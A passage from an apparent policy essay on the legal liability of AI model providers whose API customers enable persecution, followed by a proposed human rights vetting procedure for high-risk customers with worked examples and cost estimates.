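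The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Cisco had aided and abetted the abuses. Cisco appealed, and the Supreme Court could have limited its ruling to whether the statute covers helpers as well as perpetrators.

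In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Since nobody could sue the torturers on this basis, nobody could sue Cisco for helping them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rested on two main grounds: such cases almost always affect foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president, and the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress. A 2004 ruling had left open a narrow class of permissible claims, which Barrett called "a null set."

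One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a claim against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority held that the Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because a helper is at least one step removed from the torturer. The head of a model company is at least as far removed from a customer who tortures people.

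The concern about foreign policy has some substance, because to hold Cisco liable, a California court would first have had to find that China's security ministry had broken international law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, also stressed that American export rules permitted Cisco's sales. But a sale can comply with export rules and still help a torturer, and the regulators who wrote those rules were not judging what Cisco knew. After fifteen years, no court had decided whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs alleged. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs, argued in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the Court could have sent the case back to a lower court to examine the evidence.

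The majority noted that few plaintiffs had ever won a final judgment under the statute, but that many had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars. A company that cannot lose such a case has no reason to settle, so the ruling deprives victims of settlements too. In July, another defendant, the military contractor CACI (2026), cited the ruling in asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

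Congress could still create a right to sue companies that knowingly help torturers. Until it does, a foreign victim could try a negligence claim under state law, but would have to persuade the court that a company owes a duty to a stranger abroad whom its customer decided to harm.

### Amesys and Nexa

French prosecutors and judges can pursue a company under criminal law whether or not its victims have a right to sue. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting and analysing communications. After the Wall Street Journal and WikiLeaks published revelations about it in 2011, two human rights organisations filed a complaint accusing Amesys of complicity in torture. Libyan victims later told the judges how the authorities had watched, arrested and tortured them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

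TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* records how slowly the case has moved. The prosecutor's office saw insufficient grounds to investigate, but an investigating judge opened an investigation in May 2012. In 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged, reportedly showing that the services had used the technology extensively to track opponents. Judges charged the company, two executives and two employees in 2021. The following year an appeals court cancelled the charges against the employees but upheld those against the company and the executives. In April 2025 the investigation was still open, and nobody had stood trial.

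In June 2021 investigating judges also charged three current and former executives of Nexa Technologies, a successor to Amesys in the surveillance business, with complicity in torture and forced disappearances over sales to Egypt (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). Such charges require serious evidence but do not establish guilt.

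The two prosecutions have probably worried surveillance companies more than any code of practice, since an executive can go to prison for complicity in torture. They are a weaker precedent for model providers, because Amesys sold a dictator's government a system designed to intercept communications. A provider that sold ordinary access to a translation company could plausibly say it did not know what the account was for.

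### What the company must have known

How good that excuse is depends on the legal test:

| Legal test | What the company must have known | Use against a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | What it should have identified through reasonable checks | Probably none, because customers' use is outside the chain |
| French duty of vigilance | No particular knowledge; a poor plan that led to the harm is enough | Only for very large companies in France |
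| French complicity in torture | That its help would make the crime easier | Possible if French courts have jurisdiction |
| Alien Tort Statute, as applied to Cisco in 2023 | That its help would assist the crime | None since June 2026 |
| American anti-terrorism law | Enough to make it a conscious participant in the wrong | Only for American victims of certain terrorist attacks |

The cement company Lafarge paid armed groups so that its factory in Syria could keep operating. Ruling on the case in 2021, France's highest court clarified that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know that others are committing or about to commit them and that its help makes this easier, but need not share the perpetrators' aims. Under similar reasoning, a provider could not defend itself by showing that it wanted only the subscription fee.

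The American anti-terrorism test is harder to meet. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a victim of an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had helped the group by letting its supporters use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew in general that terrorists used their platforms, but they treated them like any other users and had no particular connection with the attack. Most API customers have a similar arm's-length relationship with their provider, though a customer with its own account manager and a specially adapted model has a much closer one.

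These tests give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise a provider not to investigate its customers. If staff never search for a customer's name, no email will show that they knew about the arrests, but if they find a damning report and renew the contract anyway, they create strong evidence for a prosecution.

But the legal risk comes from renewing the contract, which a provider that checks can decline to do. Deliberate ignorance is also a risky defence, because courts often treat someone who avoided learning the truth as though they had known it. Under the directive, a company may keep working with a partner without being penalised for that alone, as long as its plan to correct the harm has a reasonable prospect of success. However, a company that pays for an independent audit can still be liable under national law. Similarly, under the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles, due diligence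 helps a company show it took reasonable steps but does not automatically excuse it.

On balance, checks reduce a provider's legal risk if it acts on what it finds and increase it if it doesn't. But after the Cisco ruling, an American provider faces little risk of being sued successfully by foreign victims in either case, so its lawyers have less reason to recommend the checks.

### Complaints, assessments and investors

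About fifty governments have endorsed the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints about companies. The office can offer mediation and, in many countries, publish its view of whether the company followed the guidelines. It can't award compensation or issue binding orders.

In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied the FinFisher spyware to Bahrain. In its 2015 final statement, the contact point said it could not establish this, partly because the company would not say whether it had supplied Bahrain. It did find that Gamma had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence, and it recommended that the company adopt them. The complainants therefore got an official finding about the company's checks without proving whose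 computers had been infected or by whom, but the Bahraini activists got no money.

A complaint like this would suit a case against a model provider fairly well, because the complainants could focus on missing checks rather than a particular arrest. But most of the leading providers are American, and the contact point in Washington has traditionally declined to decide whether a company broke the guidelines. It offers mediation, which the company can refuse.

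Outside assessment is another possibility. The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies, including Google and Microsoft, agree to periodic assessments by independent assessors, who can examine internal documents and interview staff, giving them more access than journalists have. But the assessments mainly concern how a company responds to government demands for users' data or censorship. They were not designed to examine whether the company should have sold that government a service, and the full reports are not public.

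Rankings compare what companies disclose. Ranking Digital Rights scores large technology companies on their published policies, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index similarly scores model developers. In the index's first edition, in 2023, ten developers disclosed almost nothing about the people their models affected. A low score can embarrass a company into publishing more. But NSO published a great deal about its checks while some of its customers were misusing Pegasus, so a ranking based on documents might have rated it quite well.

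Investors have more direct influence because they can vote or sell their shares. In December 2022 Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, because of an unacceptable risk that it was contributing to serious human rights abuses through its customers. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company's due diligence prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. Cognyte was a small company that mainly sold surveillance products, but an investor who sells Microsoft's shares over its dealings with one military unit also gives up the profits from the rest of its business.

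### A journalist looks for a remedy

Suppose police use software from the monitoring company in the earlier example to identify a journalist who has criticised the government from an anonymous account, and then arrest her. The software sends each request to a hosted model. After eight months in prison, she escapes abroad and wants compensation.

She first has to learn that software identified her. Her file may contain only her name and the account's name, and she might reasonably suspect that a colleague betrayed her. The victims of Amesys learned more because Gaddafi's government fell and its documents became public, but she can't count on that happening in her case.

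If a former officer tells her which product the police bought, she still has to find out which model it used. The monitoring company has no reason to tell her, and the officer may never have known. If the company got access to the model through a cloud service or a gateway, its invoices may not come from the developer. She will usually get no further than this, so she won't know which company to complain to.

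If she guesses correctly, she can write to the provider. In Europe, data protection law generally gives people a right to ask what data a company holds about them. But a provider usually handles API requests on its customer's behalf, so it will probably refer her to the customer, the company that exposed her. After her eight months in prison, the provider will ordinarily have deleted the requests unless a classifier flagged them. Under zero data retention, it never stored them.

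American courts can order a company to hand over evidence for a case in another country, which might get a victim the customer's contract and the provider's emails about the sale. But she needs a case abroad first, and American privacy law may protect the content of the customer's requests to the model. The contract and emails might show that the monitoring company was a customer, but not that the model had processed her posts.

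She would also have to prove that the model made a difference. If the police comment at all, they will say that they had other sources. An expert could run her old posts through the same model to see whether it connects them with her name, but this would show only that the model could have identified her. She would also have to prove what the provider knew. Cisco's sales staff left presentations that could serve as evidence of this, but a customer who signed up online and described its business as "data analysis" may have left only a payment record.

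Finally, she needs a court. She can't safely return to the courts in her own country, where the government would be judging its own police. She can no longer bring a claim under the Alien Tort Statute in American federal courts. A French judge might investigate a French company, but probably not an American one with no connection to the crime in France. Her best chance is probably to sue the monitoring company, if it is based somewhere with independent courts, although WhatsApp needed years and a great deal of money to win against NSO.

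The remaining possibility is that the provider helps her voluntarily. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it should help to provide a remedy if it contributed to her arrest, as it arguably did. It could pay her legal and medical costs without waiting for a judgment. But even if it wanted to compensate her, it could not confirm that its model had ever processed her name unless it had kept some record of the account's activity.

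## What would a workable check on API customers look like?

Model providers already vet some customers closely, mainly those who want help with hacking or biology. No leading provider appears to have published a similar procedure for customers who might persecute people, but a provider could build most of one from existing forms, contracts and review teams.

### Vetting for cybersecurity and biology

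A model that can find a software flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on its generally available models and loosens the safeguards for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of this access in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the requirements:

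| Tier | Who can apply | What the applicant must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business details, and a description of its security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of testing experience, and background checks on staff | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems such as power grids | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

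Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without an industry credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted contract or report.

Approved customers may use the access only for their own organisation's security. Anthropic must separately approve each service they offer to clients, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. These restrictions largely avoid the problem of unknown end users, but a provider couldn't apply them to ordinary API access, which many customers buy to build products for others.

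Anthropic requires a government's testing team to name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show that it has the necessary skills. The list of requirements does not cover how that government treats its critics. This is understandable in a programme designed to prevent cyberattacks, but a team that can test phones for flaws may also be able to break into a dissident's phone.

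OpenAI asks a more useful question about governments in *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for its cybersecurity programme, where applicants must state whether they are a government entity or are applying in direct support of work for one. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can help improve security more widely. Buying a subscription does not guarantee access to the most specialised model.

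The contract terms would also work well in a human rights check. Under the cybersecurity terms, a customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any material change. OpenAI treats a false answer or an unreported change as a serious breach. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a purpose that fits the institution's mission, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

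OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to stop all misuse. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the New York Times, describes researchers who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off because of how they were using the model, without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon.

The companies have published very little about the results of their vetting. In June 2026 Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it refused, so outsiders can't tell how strict either company is.

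### Microsoft's reviews and BSR's advice

According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft requires a "sensitive uses" review if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. One example is a camera system in a public place that could discourage people from assembling.

Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% of those 450, or roughly 130, were custom solutions for customers. The report gives no number of refusals, but Microsoft has disclosed at least one. It turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to a company report covered in Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks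 of its biometric tech*.

The reviewers work with Microsoft's product and customer teams, so they may never learn of a customer who opens an account and starts sending requests. Microsoft has a stricter system for facial recognition. Customers must work directly with a Microsoft account team, apply from a work email address and choose a permitted use, and they may then use the service only for that purpose. Microsoft aims to answer within 10 business days and can ask customers to verify their details again.

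When Microsoft introduced these rules in 2022, it gave existing customers a year to apply or lose access. A provider can therefore vet customers it already has. OpenAI's organisation verification, by contrast, lets unapproved customers keep the access they started with. But a system limited to customers with an account team excludes nearly every small business, so it would suit a few dangerous capabilities better than a whole API.

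BSR, the consultancy that assessed the generative AI value chain, recommends assessing the customer as well as the proposed use. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) notes that law enforcement agencies can restrict many rights, and advises deeper checks on potentially high-risk customers. This advice is for firms that build products on models, but the reasoning applies equally to the model's provider. In its earlier study of business software, BSR also advised sellers to define in advance whom they will and won't sell to.

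### Why most customers should get light checks

Deeper checks on every customer would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 500,000 API customers and 100 of them use its models to persecute people. These figures and the others in the rest of this section are invented.

Suppose a provider has 500,000 customers, 100 of whom are abusers, and a screening method that catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless customers. Screening everyone would flag 90 abusers and 4,999 harmless customers, so fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,090 flags would be correct.

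Now suppose the provider first picks out 5,000 high-risk customers, including 80 of the 100 abusers, and checks only them. The same method flags 72 abusers and about 49 harmless customers, so 59% of the flags are right. It misses 28 abusers, eight inside the group and 20 outside it.

The 1% error rate is probably too optimistic for this group. A company that counts flood reports for a police force looks much more like an abuser than a bakery does, so a screening method will make more mistakes among high-risk customers. The last column assumes that it wrongly flags 10% of them:

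| | Everyone, 1% false flags | High-risk group, 1% false flags | High-risk group, 10% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers screened | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Abusers flagged | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| Harmless customers flagged | 4,999 | 49 | 492 |
| Share of flags that are right | Under 2% | 59% | 13% |
| Abusers missed | 10 | 28 | 28 |

If 13% of flags are right, a provider that closed every flagged account would cut off almost seven harmless customers for each abuser. A person should therefore investigate each flag before the provider closes the account.

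The difference in cost is even larger. Suppose it takes two hours to screen a customer by reading its answers and searching public sources, and another 20 hours to investigate a flag. If an employee works 1,700 hours a year, the provider would need about 650 people to screen everyone. For the high-risk group, it would need about seven, or 12 to 13 at the higher error rate, which a large provider can easily afford.

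These savings depend on how well the provider chooses the group. If the 5,000 customers included only 40 of the abusers, the provider would catch 36 and miss 64. BSR rejects the idea that a company may simply tolerate some risk to human rights, so the provider should still use automated monitoring and victims' complaints to look for abusers outside the group.

### Sorting customers

The provider should start by asking every customer a few factual questions. Will the product process information about people who don't use it? Will it identify, rank or follow individuals? Does a government body pay for it or receive its results? Microsoft already uses short factual questions for its own AI products to route each case automatically to the relevant requirements, so employees don't need to be risk experts.

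The provider can then sort customers by five criteria:

| Criterion | Usually low risk | Usually high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer type | Shops, clinics, most app makers | Police, intelligence agencies, armed forces, their suppliers, and resellers |
| Use | Drafting, translation, programming | Tracking people, or decisions about liberty, asylum or benefits |
| Place where the affected people live | Independent courts and a free press | Armed conflict or documented persecution |
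| Volume | In line with the customer's business | Large sets of records about individuals |
| Capability | Ordinary text | Analysis of faces or voices, or matching accounts to people |

A high-risk customer type or use should be enough on its own to require deeper checks. Location and usage volume should only add to other concerns, since otherwise many clinics in authoritarian states and busy online shops would face deeper checks. Low volume should never exempt a customer.

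Some customers will lie, and others will misunderstand the questions. The provider can reduce both problems by comparing the answers with the customer's website and payment details. This step takes little staff time, although some customers may give up on the form and go to a competitor. Sales staff should be able to correct an error in a customer's answers, but only the human rights team should be able to move the customer to a lower tier.

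### Questions and outside evidence

The provider should send high-risk customers a longer questionnaire about whose data they will process, where those people live, who will receive the results, what can happen to a person the system names, and whether that person can challenge a mistake. The provider should also request a copy of the customer's contract with any government client.

A contractor may reply that its contract is secret. This may well be true, but the provider then can't assess the risk and should refuse the high-risk use. The reviewer should also follow up on vague answers such as "public safety analysis".

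The next step is to look for evidence beyond what the customer has told the provider, such as court records, government tenders, the customer's advertising, and reports by journalists and human rights organisations. For the few hardest cases, the provider could pay a researcher who knows the country and its language.

Public evidence can mislead too. A new company has no record, two companies may share a name, and a government may accuse a human rights group of terrorism. The reviewer should note who made each allegation and let the customer respond, unless doing so would endanger a source. Screening the high-risk group would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six people, and most of that time would go to the questionnaire and the search.

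### Who can overrule sales

After these checks, the provider can approve the customer, approve it with limits, or refuse it. The head of human rights review should make this decision and should not report to the head of sales. The sales department could appeal to the chief executive. To approve the sale anyway, the chief executive should have to give written reasons to a board committee of directors with no stake in the sale.

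Requiring a written explanation would not stop a chief executive determined to make a sale. At NSO, the chief executive sat on both of the committees that reviewed risky deals. The explanation would at least leave evidence that the board, an auditor or a court could examine later. BSR's *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025) lists board oversight, senior management responsibility and performance incentives among its governance measures. A provider could apply such incentives by paying sales staff a commission only after the human rights team has approved the customer.

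A high-risk customer's contract should state the purpose the customer gave, require it to report changes, and ban it from passing access to anyone else without approval. The contract should also let the provider keep and examine the customer's requests for a limited time. Anthropic already requires data retention for its cybersecurity programme, with some exemptions. A provider may lose large customers over such terms, or its lawyers may negotiate them away, so any exemption should need the same approval as the sale.

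### Re-checks and suspension

The provider should repeat the check when something relevant changes, such as when a customer gains a new owner or government client, asks for a more dangerous capability, or suddenly sends many more requests. It should also do so after changes outside the customer's company, such as a new law against criticising the government or a credible report of abuse. The highest-risk customers also need a check every year, in case the provider misses one of these changes.

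If the list of triggers is too long, reviewers will spend their time on trivial changes. If a fifth of the 5,000 high-risk customers need a new two-hour check in a year, that adds 2,000 hours, slightly more than one person works in that time. A small rise in traffic should therefore trigger an automated question to the customer, while a new contract with a secret police force should go to a reviewer the same day.

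A member of the human rights team should always be on call with the power to suspend an account without asking sales, because the team can't wait for a committee when someone is in immediate danger. The on-call reviewer should first preserve the relevant records, where the law allows, and should block only the abusive use if other people depend on the service. An enemy of a human rights group could send a false complaint to get the group's account suspended, so a second reviewer should examine each suspension within a few days.

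OpenAI reserves the right to suspend cybersecurity customers without a refund. A human rights check needs the same power to suspend, but a provider that finds it was wrong should restore access quickly and refund the customer. The lost revenue would give providers a reason to avoid careless suspensions.

### Appeals, complaints and reports

A provider that cuts off a customer should explain why, unless the explanation would expose a witness, and should let the customer appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Applicants turned down for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days. This is sensible for those who forgot a document, but an abusive customer could reapply repeatedly to learn which answers work. Providers should therefore keep earlier applications and compare new ones with them.

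People who may have been harmed also need a way to complain. Microsoft has a link for reporting abuse of its facial recognition service, but victims often won't know which company to contact. Providers could jointly fund one complaints office that accepts reports in many languages, works with local human rights organisations, and asks each provider to search its own records.

Such an office would be an attractive target for a government that wants to know who has complained. It should collect as few names as possible and never send a complaint to the customer without the complainant's consent. Translation, security and investigation would probably make the office one of the most expensive parts of the procedure, so sharing the cost makes sense. The office should send serious cases to the human rights team and the board committee, so that the sales department can't settle them quietly.

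Finally, the provider should publish how many high-risk customers it approved, limited, refused and suspended, how many appeals succeeded, and how often the chief executive overruled the human rights team. These numbers would be easy to compile, but a company could make itself look stricter by counting incomplete forms as refusals. An outside auditor should therefore examine a sample of the cases, including approvals, because sales that the provider should have refused will appear only among the approvals.

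### Two people and an app

Two developers in Lisbon are making an app that helps asylum seekers understand letters from the immigration authorities. Users photograph a letter, and the model explains it in their own language. The developers tell the provider that the app processes only what its users send, doesn't rank or track anyone, and has no government client, and they get access within minutes.

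Three months later, a classifier flags the account because many of the letters mention torture, arrests and political parties. A reviewer looks at the app's website and a few of the flagged requests, sees that people are asking about their own cases, and clears the account in half an hour. The reviewer should also record why the account is harmless, so that the developers don't face the same questions every month.

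If the immigration authority later offers to buy the app to help decide asylum claims, the two developers will have to tell the provider. The provider should then check the new use before it begins, even though the developers and their software have not changed.

### A contractor for an interior ministry

A company with 40 employees wants to analyse social media for an interior ministry. It describes the purpose as "early warning of public emergencies" and expects to spend $3 million a year. Both the client and the use put it in the high-risk group, so a reviewer asks who will receive the results. The company explains that the ministry will get daily summaries and can request the social media accounts behind them.

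The reviewer then finds the ministry's tender, which asks bidders to help identify "instigators" before protests. Two human rights organisations have separately documented that the ministry's police arrested people for posts criticising the president. The company replies that it has no control over arrests. If that is true, it also can't protect anyone its product identifies.

As a compromise, the sales director proposes that the model only count posts about floods and fires and never return an account name. The provider could reasonably accept this for a ministry in a country with independent courts and no such record, with yearly checks and a ban on results about individuals. It should refuse here because the contractor would still have the original posts, and could easily match them to the model's labels and give the ministry the names.

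The head of human rights review refuses the sale. The sales director appeals to the chief executive, who, to overrule the refusal, would have to explain to the board committee why $3 million justifies the risk of more arrests. If the chief executive upholds the refusal, the customer can also appeal. New evidence that the ministry had cancelled the tender would be a good reason to reconsider, but a promise to use the model responsibly would not.

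### A reseller

A reseller might sell access to the provider's model to 2,000 small businesses. The provider can't investigate them all, but it can require the reseller to ask its clients the provider's sorting questions, give each client a separate identifier, and submit high-risk clients for approval before they get access. The reseller may worry that the provider will steal its clients, so the provider's human rights team should keep their names from the sales department.

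A month after the refusal, the contractor applies to the reseller through a newly registered sister company, which it describes as a marketing agency. The reseller approves the company as a low-risk client. If the provider audits a random sample of 100 clients, it has a 5% chance of checking this one. The provider would do better to audit clients that are new, process many records about individuals, or share an owner or address with a company it has refused.

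In this case the two companies share a director, so the provider finds the connection and asks the reseller to suspend the client. Because the client has its own identifier, the other 1,999 businesses can keep working. If the contractor had used a director with no known ties to the contractor, the provider would probably have missed the connection until the requests changed or somebody complained.

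The reseller also has a reason to approve doubtful clients, since it earns money from each of them. The provider should therefore pay for some of the audits and let its human rights team, not the manager responsible for the reseller's account, decide whether to end the contract. If the reseller repeatedly lets in clients it should have reported, the provider may have to cut off all 2,000 clients, after giving the harmless ones time to open accounts elsewhere.
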